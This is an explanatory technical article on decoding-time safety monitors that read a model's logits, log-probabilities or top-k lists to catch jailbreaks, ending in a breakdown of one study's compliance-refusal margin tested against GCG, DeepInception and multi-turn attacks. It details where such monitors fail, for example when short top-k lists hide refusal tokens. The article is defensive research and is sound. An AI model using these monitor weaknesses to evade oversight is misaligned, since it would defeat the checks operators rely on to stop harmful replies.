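# Full logits, chosen-token log-probabilities and top-k outputs in decoding-time safety monitoring

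## How a model scores the next token, and how much of that a user sees

A large language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this loop decoding. Decoding-time safety monitoring means checking the reply during this loop, so that the operator can cut off a harmful answer before it is complete. Some monitors use only the text written so far, while others also use the scores, because these include likely alternatives the model didn't pick. An outside user usually gets at most a handful of these scores, and whether that is enough depends on which ones the monitor needs.

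### Tokens, logits and probabilities

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Every model has a fixed set of tokens, called its vocabulary. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a safety monitor on four open models whose vocabularies range from 32,768 tokens in Mistral-7B to 256,000 in Gemma-2-9B.

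Tokens are not always whole words, which can make a measurement invalid. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), a study of language models that approve or refuse requests inside a chain of AI agents, compares a model's score for the word APPROVE with its score for REFUSE. The study had to drop one model, Phi-3.5-mini, because it used the same first token for both words, so the comparison could not distinguish approval from refusal.

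The scores come out of the model's last layer. By that point the network has turned the whole text so far into a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is one number per token, the logit. In the early LLaMA models, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden numbers become 32,000 logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and on its own it means little. To get probabilities the model applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

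$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, the log-probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and every less likely token has a negative value. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

so a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant, and at any one step that constant is the same for all tokens.

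Suppose a model has only five tokens and is about to write the first word of its answer to a dubious request. The numbers are invented:

| Token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.641 | −0.44 |
| I | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| The | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| To | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.032 | −3.44 |
| Sorry | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.004 | −5.44 |

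The middle column adds up to 85.16, whose logarithm is 4.44, and subtracting 4.44 from each logit gives the last column. "Here" stands 1.0 above "I" in logits, and it stands 1.0 above "I" in log-probabilities too. This holds for any two tokens $a$ and $b$ at the same step, because the constant cancels:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = \Big(z_a - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) - \Big(z_b - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}\Big) = z_a - z_b$$

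In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for programmers, a model asked to complete "My least favorite TV" gave "show" a log-probability of −0.577 (56%) and "My" one of −0.827 (44%). The two logits therefore differed by 0.25, although the programmer never saw either logit.

The same cancellation works for averages. The mean log-probability of one group of tokens minus the mean of another equals the difference in their mean logits, since the constant appears once on each side. A monitor that relies on such a difference therefore doesn't need raw logits, provided it gets log-probabilities for the right tokens. Log-probabilities do lose the common level of the scores. Adding 10 to every logit in the table leaves the last two columns unchanged. That shift would change the input to a monitor that compares one token's raw logit with a fixed threshold, but nobody could detect it from log-probabilities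 alone. The constant also changes from step to step, so it does not cancel when a monitor compares a token's log-probability at the first word with its log-probability at the fifth.

### Picking the token

The program then uses the probabilities to choose a token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", the program appends it and computes a new distribution for the longer text, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. Greedy decoding instead always picks the most likely token.

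Operators can also reshape the distribution before the draw, usually by changing the temperature. The program divides every logit by this number before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. At temperature 2, "Here" in the five-token example falls from 64% to 44%, while "Sorry" rises from 0.4% to 3.6%.

Another control is top-k sampling, which limits the draw to the k most likely tokens. It is easy to confuse with a top-k list, which some interfaces send with a reply to show likely tokens and their log-probabilities, without restricting what the model can write. With top-2 sampling, the example model could write only "Here" or "I", with probabilities rescaled to 73% and 27%. With a top-2 list and ordinary sampling, the user would see those two tokens at their original 64% and 24%, and the model could still write "Sorry".

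### Why a monitor might read the scores

A decoding-time monitor is a check that runs during generation and can stop the reply before it is complete. It does not have to use the model's scores. Constitutional Classifiers, for example, judge the partial text at each token and can halt the model. Early in a reply, however, there is little text to judge. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same few opening words can lead to a safe reply or an unsafe one, and that a monitor limited to those words misses the relative likelihood of the alternatives.

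For safety, the most important alternative is usually a refusal. Refusals tend to open in a few stock ways, so a single first token can indicate one quite well, though which token depends on the model. *SDialog* (2025) averaged Llama-3 8B's first-token probabilities over a set of requests. "I", as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", averaged 0.95 on harmful requests, while the top token on harmless requests, "Here", averaged only 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, which most often begin with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%). Qwen3-8B also refuses with "As a language model...", so a refusal monitor for that model has to check for "As" too.

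A model can give some probability to refusing a prompt and some to answering it, so sampling can produce either. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the replies were still refusals. But for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was a coherent reply that did not refuse. A user who saw only the text of one reply could not tell how likely the other outcome was.

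Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) found in *Toxicity Detection for Free* that when Llama 2 answers a toxic prompt, a refusal is often still more probable than it would be for a harmless prompt, but not probable enough to be the reply. They measured this in two ways on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts. The slower method sampled 100 replies to each prompt and counted the refusals. The faster one read the logit of a single token, such as "Sorry" or "I", at the first position of the reply. With the best threshold, both methods classified about 80% of the prompts correctly. When at most 1% of benign prompts could be flagged, counting refusals caught no toxic prompts, while the logit of "I" caught 31%.

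Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to sampling error. If the model refuses some benign prompt nearly every time, all 100 samples may be refusals, and then no toxic prompt can score higher, whereas a logit has no upper limit. The 31% is a rough figure because the test used only 100 benign prompts, 1% of which is a single prompt, but the mechanism does not depend on the size of the test. They also found that raw logits worked better than probabilities for these single-token detectors, so the common level of the scores seems to carry some information in this case.

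The prompts that worry operators most are jailbreaks, which are built to make a model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. The standard measure of how well jailbreaks work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful reply. It is calculated by giving each finished reply a yes-or-no label. Park and colleagues object that this label does not distinguish attacks where the model nearly refused from attacks where it was never close to refusing.

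Researchers often report a monitor's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One signal that Park and colleagues tested, the step at which refusal tokens first outscore compliant ones, has an AUC of 0.784, so it would rank a successful and a failed jailbreak correctly about 78% of the time. An AUC pools all possible thresholds, but an operator with mostly harmless traffic can use only the strict ones. Two detectors with similar AUCs can differ widely at those thresholds, as the two methods of Hu and colleagues did.

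### Six levels of access

How much of this a monitor can read depends on what the interface returns. From least to most:

1. Text only: the user gets the words of the reply.
2. Log-probability of the written token: each token of the reply comes with the logarithm of its own probability.
3. Top-k list: at each step the user gets the k most likely tokens with their log-probabilities.
4. Chosen-token log-probabilities: the user names certain tokens and gets their log-probabilities, whatever their rank.
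5. Full logits: the user gets the score of every token in the vocabulary at each step.
6. Internal activations and weights: the user can read the hidden states behind the logits and the trained numbers that produce them.

In the five-token example, if the model writes "Here", a user with text-only access sees only that token. Access to chosen-token log-probabilities adds its value, −0.44, and a top-2 list also shows "I" at −1.44. A user who wants the log-probability of "Sorry" has to request that token by name, which returns −5.44, or get the full set of logits.

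The order is not strictly cumulative. A user who names a token can get its log-probability without learning which tokens are most likely. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested how well models reason about other people's beliefs. For some models, the researchers sent at most four tokens at a time and got back log-probabilities for only those tokens. That was enough to compare "true" with "false", but it would not be enough for a monitor that needs the overall shape of the distribution.

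A researcher who sees only text can still estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly. *Silence Is Endorsement* took the probability of APPROVE directly from the log-probabilities of open models. For hosted models that returned only text, it sampled five responses per case and counted the approvals, so each estimate could only be a multiple of 0.2. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor with access to the model's internals, which computes its safety score from the hidden states during generation, without running the model a second time.

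Writers on AI auditing generally use a coarser scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (limited access to the internals) and white-box (full access). Log-probabilities, logits and some activations fall under grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also puts "sampling probabilities" and "some activation patterns" in one middle category. This scale is too coarse for designing a monitor, because a list of five tokens and a vector of 256,000 logits both count as grey-box, though it may be fine for a contract between a company and its auditors.

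The level of access matters much more for some monitors than for others. Park and colleagues report that their measure needs full logits or the log-probabilities of particular tokens, and that a list of the 20 most likely tokens is not enough. Huang and colleagues build a working monitor from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, although both methods read the same kind of scores from the same stage of the reply.

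## What a list of the k most likely tokens leaves undetermined

Those two monitors differ in how much they depend on unlikely tokens. A top-k list gives exact log-probabilities for k tokens. A user knows only the total probability of the remaining tokens and that none of them is more likely than the last one on the list. That is nearly as good as having every score for some measurements, but almost useless for others that depend heavily on tokens the model would hardly ever write.

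This section uses the example of a model that has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and returns its 20 most likely next tokens. Their probabilities add up to 0.995, so the tail mass, the total probability of all the other tokens, is 0.005. The 20th token has a probability of 0.0001. A monitor watches a lexicon, a fixed set of 51 tokens that point to a refusal. Only one of them is among the 20 returned, with a probability of 0.002.

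These probabilities are invented, but their sizes are realistic. The refusal phrases that Park and colleagues use turn into 51 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), a study of detecting false statements from log-probabilities, found that the top 20 tokens hold 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, leaving a tail mass of 0.003 to 0.05. The example's 0.005 is therefore near the favourable end of that range.

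### One missing token

Write $p_{(k)}$ for the last listed probability and $m$ for the tail mass. A missing token $v$ cannot be more likely than the last listed token, or it would be on the list itself. It also cannot have more probability than the whole tail. So

$$0 < p_v \le \min\big(p_{(k)},\, m\big)$$

In the example, the smaller of the two numbers is 0.0001. The softmax never produces an exact zero, but its output can be arbitrarily close to zero. The probability of a missing token therefore lies in a narrow range, while its log-probability is at most ln 0.0001 = −9.21 and has no lower limit. Values of −12, −20 and −50 are all consistent with the same list.

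*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used this ceiling when comparing language models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans. The interfaces returned at most 100 or 10 log-probabilities. When an answer letter was missing from the list, the study assigned it the smaller of the total unlisted probability and the lowest listed probability, and noted that this was an upper bound.

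A token missing from the list can have a log-probability far below the ceiling set by the tail mass. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) studies distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the probabilities of another (the teacher). The student received the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, which held 99.99% of the probability. One special token decides whether a reply becomes a call to an external tool. On 500 prompts that called for a plain answer, this token made the list only 0.4% of the time. Its median rank was about 236 and its average probability was 6.14 × 10⁻⁸, which has a logarithm of −16.6. The tail mass of 0.0001 gives a ceiling of only −9.2. A list of 256 tokens still included it on just 52.2% of the prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token that starts a tool call was missing from a list of that length on all 500 prompts.

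Knowing the model's last layer is also not enough to recover the full distribution from a short list. Each logit is a known linear combination of the numbers in the hidden state, so each listed value constrains that state, and the state determines all the other logits. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) calculate in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that the ratios between k listed probabilities give k − 1 linear equations for a hidden state of d numbers, so they determine the full distribution only when k is at least d + 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so a list of 20 tokens gives 19 equations and leaves at least 4,077 dimensions free. The tail mass adds only one more equation. On seven open models, Khanbayov and Kurban could exactly reconstruct the distribution once k reached d + 1.

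### The total probability of a lexicon

The simplest thing a monitor can do with a lexicon is add up the probabilities of its tokens. The visible token contributes 0.002. The 50 missing ones contribute at least nothing and at most 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005, which here happens to equal the tail mass. In general, with $r$ missing lexicon tokens,

$$P_{\text{visible}} \;\le\; P_{\text{lexicon}} \;\le\; P_{\text{visible}} + \min\big(r\,p_{(k)},\, m\big)$$

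The total probability of refusal tokens therefore lies between 0.2% and 0.7%. The upper figure is 3.5 times the lower one, but the gap is only half a percentage point. The list is enough to show that the total is below an alarm threshold of 5%, but not whether it reaches a threshold of 0.5%.

The same reasoning applies to any score that weights outcomes by their probability. If each possible next token gets a risk between 0 and 1, the missing tokens can add at most $m$ to the average risk.

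*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) read the probabilities of answer letters from lists of the 200 most likely tokens. The lists contained every valid letter on only 78.6% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and 84.0% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. But the missing letters had very little probability, so coverage measured by probability mass stayed above 96% on every dataset.

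### The mean log-probability, and the margin between two means

A mean of log-probabilities behaves very differently, because it gives each token the same weight however unlikely the token is. Park and colleagues average the ten highest-scoring tokens of a lexicon. In the example one of those ten is visible, with a log-probability of ln 0.002 = −6.21, and nine are missing. Putting all nine at their ceiling gives the highest possible mean:

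$$\frac{-6.21 + 9 \times (-9.21)}{10} = -8.91$$

The lexicon's mean log-probability has no lower bound. If the nine missing tokens each have a log-probability of −11, the mean is (−6.21 − 99)/10 = −10.52. If they are each at −16, it is (−6.21 − 144)/10 = −15.02. The list is the same in both cases. The nine tokens have a total probability of about 0.00015 in the first case and 0.000001 in the second, and other tokens in the tail can easily make up the difference. The mean therefore differs by 4.5 between the two cases, while the lexicon's total probability differs by only 0.015 percentage points.

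The compliance-refusal margin is the mean for a lexicon of compliance tokens, such as "Sure", minus the mean for the refusal lexicon. A positive margin means the model leans towards complying. Suppose the compliance mean is −13. If the unlisted refusal tokens are at −11, the margin is −13 + 10.52, or about −2.5. If they are at −16, it is −13 + 15.02, or about +2.0. The same top-k list is therefore compatible with a model that leans towards refusing and with one that leans towards complying.

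When both lexicons have missing tokens among their ten, the margin is unbounded in both directions. Lower values for the missing compliance tokens can make it arbitrarily negative, and lower values for the missing refusal tokens can make it arbitrarily positive. The list is more useful when it contains all ten tokens of one lexicon. If all ten compliance tokens are visible and average −5, the margin is at least −5 + 8.91 = 3.91, which establishes its sign but not its size.

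### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token has probability 1, and in the example it reaches its maximum of ln 128,000 = 11.76 nats when all tokens are equally likely. The list gives the contribution of the 20 visible tokens exactly, so only the sum over the tail is uncertain.

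That sum is smallest when the tail sits on as few tokens as possible. No missing token has a probability above 0.0001, so the factor ln(1/*p*) is at least 9.21 for each of them. The tail therefore adds at least 0.005 × 9.21 = 0.046 nats, which is what 50 tokens at 0.0001 each would contribute. The sum is largest when all 127,980 missing tokens are equally likely:

$$0.005 \times \ln\frac{127{,}980}{0.005} = 0.005 \times 17.06 = 0.085$$

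The uncertainty is 0.039 nats on a scale that runs to 11.76. It is small because logarithms grow slowly. The probability of a single tail token differs by a factor of about 2,560 between the two extremes, while ln(1/*p*) differs by a factor of less than two.

A larger tail widens the range. With a tail mass of 0.05, the least favourable figure from *HALT*, and a 20th probability of 0.001, the tail adds between 0.35 and 0.74 nats to the entropy, a range ten times as wide. Some models have heavy tails even beyond long lists. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the median probability outside the top 1,024 tokens was about 0.0005 for two Qwen3 models but 0.012 for Gemma-3-4B. A monitor can at least compute the tail mass from the list at every step, and so detect when its entropy estimate is poor. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025)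 proposes a similar check, which compares the entropy of the visible tokens with the most that the missing ones could add.

Many detectors, *HALT* among them, first rescale the listed probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then take the entropy. *AdaKP* (2026), a method for training models to reason, includes a proof for this version. If $\varepsilon$ is the tail mass, the true entropy exceeds the rescaled estimate by at most

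$$\varepsilon \ln |V| + H_2(\varepsilon)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H_2(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. In the example this comes to 0.059 + 0.031 = 0.090 nats.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between entropy computed from the top 20 tokens and entropy computed from the full vocabulary. A high correlation does not rule out a constant error, but a monitor can tolerate such an error if it only ranks steps by entropy or sets its threshold on the same truncated measure.

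### Confidence after rescaling by a temperature

Some detectors raise the temperature before they read a probability. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, flag a prompt when the largest probability for the model's first token is low. With Llama models, that probability is often close to 1 for both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so Chen and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature above 1 to make the difference easier to detect.

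Their small example shows that raising the temperature can reverse which of two prompts has the higher top-token probability. Prompt A gives three tokens the logits 10, 9 and 1, and prompt B gives them 10, 8 and 8. At temperature 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B. At temperature 2, it has 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B. B's top probability falls further because its remaining probability is split between two tokens, while almost all of A's is on one. A user who saw only each prompt's top probability at temperature 1 could not have predicted the reversal.

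This rescaling does not need the raw logits, because the shared constant cancels here too. At temperature $T$ the new probabilities are

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The denominator is the problem because it sums over the whole vocabulary. At temperature 2 it sums the square roots of the token probabilities, which makes small probabilities count for much more relative to large ones.

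In the main example the tail contributes least to this sum when it consists of 50 tokens at 0.0001. Each has a square root of 0.01, and together they add 0.5. It contributes most when all 127,980 missing tokens share the mass equally:

$$127{,}980 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.005}{127{,}980}} = \sqrt{127{,}980 \times 0.005} = 25.3$$

The upper figure is about 50 times the lower one. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.81, whose square root is 0.9, and the square roots of all 20 listed probabilities add up to 2. After rescaling, the top token's probability lies between 0.9/27.3 and 0.9/2.5, or between 3% and 36%. Using only the listed tokens would give 0.9/2, or 45%, which is outside that range.

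Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect. At temperature 0.5 the program squares each probability, and the whole tail adds at most 0.005 × 0.0001 = 0.0000005 to the sum. The top token alone adds 0.66, so leaving out the tail barely changes the result.

### What the usual repairs assume

Programmers usually want a single number instead of a range, so they fill in the missing values. The table applies two common rules to the example. One sets the probability of every missing token to zero, and the other sets each of these probabilities to the 20th listed value.

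| Quantity | Range that fits the list | Missing tokens at zero | Missing tokens at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the lexicon | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Mean of ten lexicon log-probabilities | −8.91 or lower | minus infinity | −8.91 |
| Tail's contribution to entropy | 0.046 to 0.085 | 0 | 118 |
| Tail's contribution to the sum of square roots | 0.5 to 25.3 | 0 | 1,280 |

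Setting the probabilities of missing tokens to zero assumes that the model would never write them. This does little harm to the total probability of a lexicon, since the error cannot exceed the tail mass, but it makes a mean of logarithms minus infinity. A program can avoid this by skipping the missing tokens and averaging the rest, as Park and colleagues did when they simulated short lists. In the example, only the visible token remains, so the mean becomes −6.21. This is too high, because the list implies that the true mean is at most −8.91.

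Using the 20th value assumes that every missing token only just failed to make the list. This gives an upper bound on the mean, so any error is an overestimate. A margin is biased towards whichever lexicon has more tokens missing or has them ranked lower. The rule also works only for a few tokens. Applied to the whole tail, it would give the missing tokens a total probability of 12.8, which explains the absurd entries in the last column.

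A variant divides the unlisted probability mass among the tokens of interest. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for missing answer letters in a survey, splitting the remaining mass equally with a cap on each share. The effect is small with a few answer letters, but applying the method to the refusal lexicon would give each of the 50 missing tokens a probability of 0.0001, which assumes that the tail contains only refusal words.

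Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice between the two rules in the table affects a probability-weighted quantity. They asked models to play characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5, and read the probabilities of the six digits from OpenAI's lists of 20 tokens. They calculated their two summary scores under both rules at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. Even for the most affected model, the choice of rule changed one score by less than 0.0037 and the other by less than 0.00004. This is consistent with the wide range for temperature 2, because Costa and colleagues divide by the sum over the six digits only, so the other tokens in the tail don't affect the calculation. The result does not support either rule for a mean of log-probabilities, where a digit with almost no probability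 would count as much as the most likely one.

Renormalising means dividing the listed probabilities by their sum, here 0.995. This assumes that the missing probability belongs to the listed tokens in proportion to their listed probabilities. It keeps the ratios between listed tokens but erases the tail mass. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with twelve tokens in which four selected tokens hold 80% of the probability in one distribution and 40% in another. After renormalising, the four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% in both cases, so the missing probability cannot be recovered from these numbers alone.

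A safer method keeps the raw probabilities and adds one entry for all other tokens, often called a bucket. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trains a student model this way, with 20 tokens and one bucket. The bucket avoids guessing the probabilities of individual tokens in the tail but doesn't recover them. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that GPT models transcribe from images, computes entropy with such a bucket. In the example, the bucket adds 0.005 × ln(1/0.005) = 0.026 nats, less than the true minimum of 0.046, because it treats the whole tail as a single token. For this reason, the study calls its figure a lower bound.

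The last option is to assume a shape for the tail. *Sparse Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that a user cannot apply a temperature to missing probabilities, and lists possible substitutes such as Zipf's law, under which probability falls steadily with rank, and the highest-entropy distribution that fits the list. The second is not neutral, because in the example it spreads the tail evenly over all 127,980 tokens, which gives the highest possible sum of square roots, 25.3, and the lowest possible confidence in the top token.

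### Why log-probabilities for the lexicon are enough

None of these repairs recovers the margin, but an interface that returns log-probabilities for tokens the user names would make them unnecessary. Let $C$ be the set of compliance tokens that enter the average at some step, $R$ the set of refusal tokens, and $A$ the constant that separates logits from log-probabilities at that step, so that $\log p_v = z_v - A$. Then

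$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v\in C}\log p_v-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v\in R}\log p_v
=\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v\in C}z_v-A\Big)-\Big(\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v\in R}z_v-A\Big)$$

The constants cancel, as they do for two single tokens, so only the margin remains. Park and colleagues average ten tokens on each side, but the two sides would need the same number of tokens only if the monitor subtracted sums instead of means.

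The monitor must also pick the right ten tokens from each lexicon, which it can do from log-probabilities because subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change their order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the monitor needs values for 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens at each step, or 0.08% of the vocabulary. These values must come from the model's distribution before temperature scaling. If the interface has already divided the logits by a temperature, the margin is divided by the same number but keeps its sign.

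The same hundred or so values also give the exact total probability of each lexicon, but not the entropy or the confidence after rescaling, which depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

Shen and colleagues trained a student model on lists of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and the student called a tool in 14.2% of the cases where it should have answered directly. They then trained it again, adding the teacher's exact score for the token that opens a tool call whenever the list left that token out. Adding the score only at the first position of a reply barely helped, because the student made its calls later in the reply instead. Adding it at every position cut the rate to 3.7%, but the student also made fewer of the calls it should have made.

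## The compliance-refusal margin, and the test that truncated it

In Temporal Logit Observability, published in May 2026, Park and colleagues built a monitoring method around the compliance-refusal margin. They used it mainly to study how a jailbreak unfolds during a reply, but also derived a rule for stopping replies early. The method needs no training or hidden states, but it needs scores for about a hundred tokens at every step. When Park and colleagues replaced those scores with simulated top-k lists, the margin became unusable, as expected, because there is no lower bound on a missing token's log-probability. Their test does not show whether a short list is also useless for catching jailbreaks.

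### From 47 phrases to one number

The refusal lexicon starts from 26 English phrases. Some are stock openings, such as "I can't", "I must decline" and "Sorry", and others are words that often appear in refusals, such as "policy", "illegal" and "dangerous". The compliance lexicon starts from 21 phrases, including "Sure", "Here's", "Step 1", "Tutorial" and "Comprehensive".

A program splits each phrase into the model's tokens, once with a leading space and once without, and adds every token to the lexicon. It ignores the order of the tokens, so "Step 1" adds "Step" and "1" as separate entries, and "I can't" adds "I". The lexicons therefore include tokens that are common in all kinds of English text. Park and colleagues accept this as a deliberate simplification.

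The 47 phrases become 76 tokens in Mistral-7B (36 for refusal and 40 for compliance), 100 in Gemma-2-9B (48 and 52), and 103 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (51 and 52). Park and colleagues report 74 to 102 unique tokens, so one or two tokens probably belong to both lexicons. "Can" is a likely candidate because it occurs in both "I can't" and "You can".

At each step $t$ the monitor averages the ten highest logits in each lexicon and subtracts one mean from the other:

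$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

Averaging ten tokens stops a sudden jump in one of them from deciding the result. Park and colleagues then summarise the series of margins in three ways:

- The margin before generation, $S_0$, comes from the logits at the end of the prompt.
- The mean margin covers either the whole reply or its first few tokens.
- The crossing time is the first step of the reply at which the margin falls below zero. Replies in which this never happens all tie for the latest rank.

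The margin before generation, $S_0$, should equal $S_1$, because the first token is chosen from the logits at the end of the prompt. Their reported AUCs differ by only 0.001 on each of the four models.

### Twelve combinations of model and attack

Park and colleagues tested each of the four models against three kinds of jailbreak. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes the model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. DeepInception wraps the request in a fixed fictional template. Multi-turn context manipulation sends three messages that make the topic seem normal, then the harmful request, while keeping the model's answers in the conversation.

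Each of the twelve conditions used 60 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with greedy decoding. That gave 720 replies, and Park and colleagues collected another 720 by putting harmless requests into the same attack formats. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, labeled 285 of the 720 attacks (39.6%) as successful, with rates between 5% and 80% in individual conditions.

These labels are noisy. Two people also labelled 240 replies, a sample weighted towards cases where automatic judges disagreed. After resolving their disagreements, they judged 108 of the replies ambiguous or only partly compliant. Llama-Guard agreed with them on 102 of the 132 clear cases.

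The method's main purpose is to compare attacks that succeed equally often. Raw margins are on different scales in different models, so Park and colleagues convert them into a relative position:

$$\text{RP} = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average of a margin summary over successful attacks, all harmful prompts, or harmless requests in the same attack format. A value of 0 means successful attacks have the same average as all harmful prompts, and 1 means they have the same average as the harmless requests. Each condition is a point on a plane, with one coordinate computed from the margin before generation and the other from the mean margin. DeepInception on Llama and GCG on Mistral succeed at almost the same rate, 55.0% and 56.7%, but their points are 1.01 apart, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.35. Attacks with similar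 success rates can therefore have quite different margins during the reply.

The measure gets weaker as more attacks succeed, because the average over all harmful prompts includes the successful ones. The numerator equals the difference between the averages for successful and failed attacks, multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. If 80% of attacks succeed, the numerator is a fifth of that difference. In five of the twelve conditions, the position of successful attacks did not differ reliably from that of harmful prompts overall.

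### How well the margin predicts a harmful reply

A monitor needs to tell successful attacks from failed ones. Park and colleagues report one AUC for all 720 replies pooled and one for each of the twelve conditions. The last column gives the average of the twelve per-condition AUCs.

| Signal | AUC, all replies pooled | AUC, average of the 12 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
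| Mean margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Mean margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Keyword baseline | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| Mean margin, first three tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| Margin before generation | 0.680 | 0.705 |

Crossing time has the highest pooled AUC, 0.036 above a refusal-keyword baseline, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.750 to 0.816 for crossing time and 0.715 to 0.780 for keywords). In the second column, crossing time scores below the keyword baseline. A signal can raise its pooled AUC just by telling conditions apart. On Mistral, for example, DeepInception succeeds 80% of the time and the multi-turn attack 5%, so a signal that was merely higher under DeepInception would rank many replies correctly. That doesn't help an operator who faces one model and one kind of attack.

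The mean margin over the whole reply does best within conditions, but it is only available once the reply is finished. The mean over the first five tokens is the better guide for a decoding-time monitor, and it leads the keywords by 0.015 within conditions. These figures are slightly generous because Park and colleagues chose each signal's direction separately in every condition, so no AUC could fall below 0.5. A working monitor has to fix the direction in advance.

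The results behind these averages also vary widely. On Llama with GCG, crossing time has an AUC of 0.987, but only five of the 60 attacks succeeded. On Qwen with GCG, where 46 succeeded, its AUC is 0.519, and no margin summary exceeds 0.550. The pooled AUC of crossing time also depends on the judge. It is 0.734 with a HarmBench classifier and 0.804 with GPT-4o, a difference about twice the margin's lead over the keywords.

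Subtracting one lexicon's score from the other's works better than using either alone. In eleven of the conditions, the mean margin over the whole reply had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal lexicon alone and 0.518 for the compliance lexicon alone. The two lexicon means have a correlation of 0.979, so most of their movement is shared and has little to do with safety. Some of this shared movement may be the constant that separates logits from log-probabilities. When Park and colleagues scored each lexicon by log-probability on a small set of 60 Llama replies, the compliance lexicon alone had an AUC of 0.932, the same as the margin, and the refusal lexicon alone had an AUC of 0.915.

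### Comparison with hidden-state probes

An operator who runs the model can read its hidden states instead. Park and colleagues compared the margin with a refusal direction, a method associated with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged the hidden states halfway through the network separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and used the difference between the averages as the direction. A reply's score is how far its hidden states point in that direction.

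Averaged over the four models, this score has an AUC of 0.826 for the whole reply, and the mean margin has 0.744. With only the first five tokens the figures are 0.753 and 0.694. Two models account for the gap:

| Model | Hidden-state direction | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.874 | 0.943 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.797 | 0.796 |
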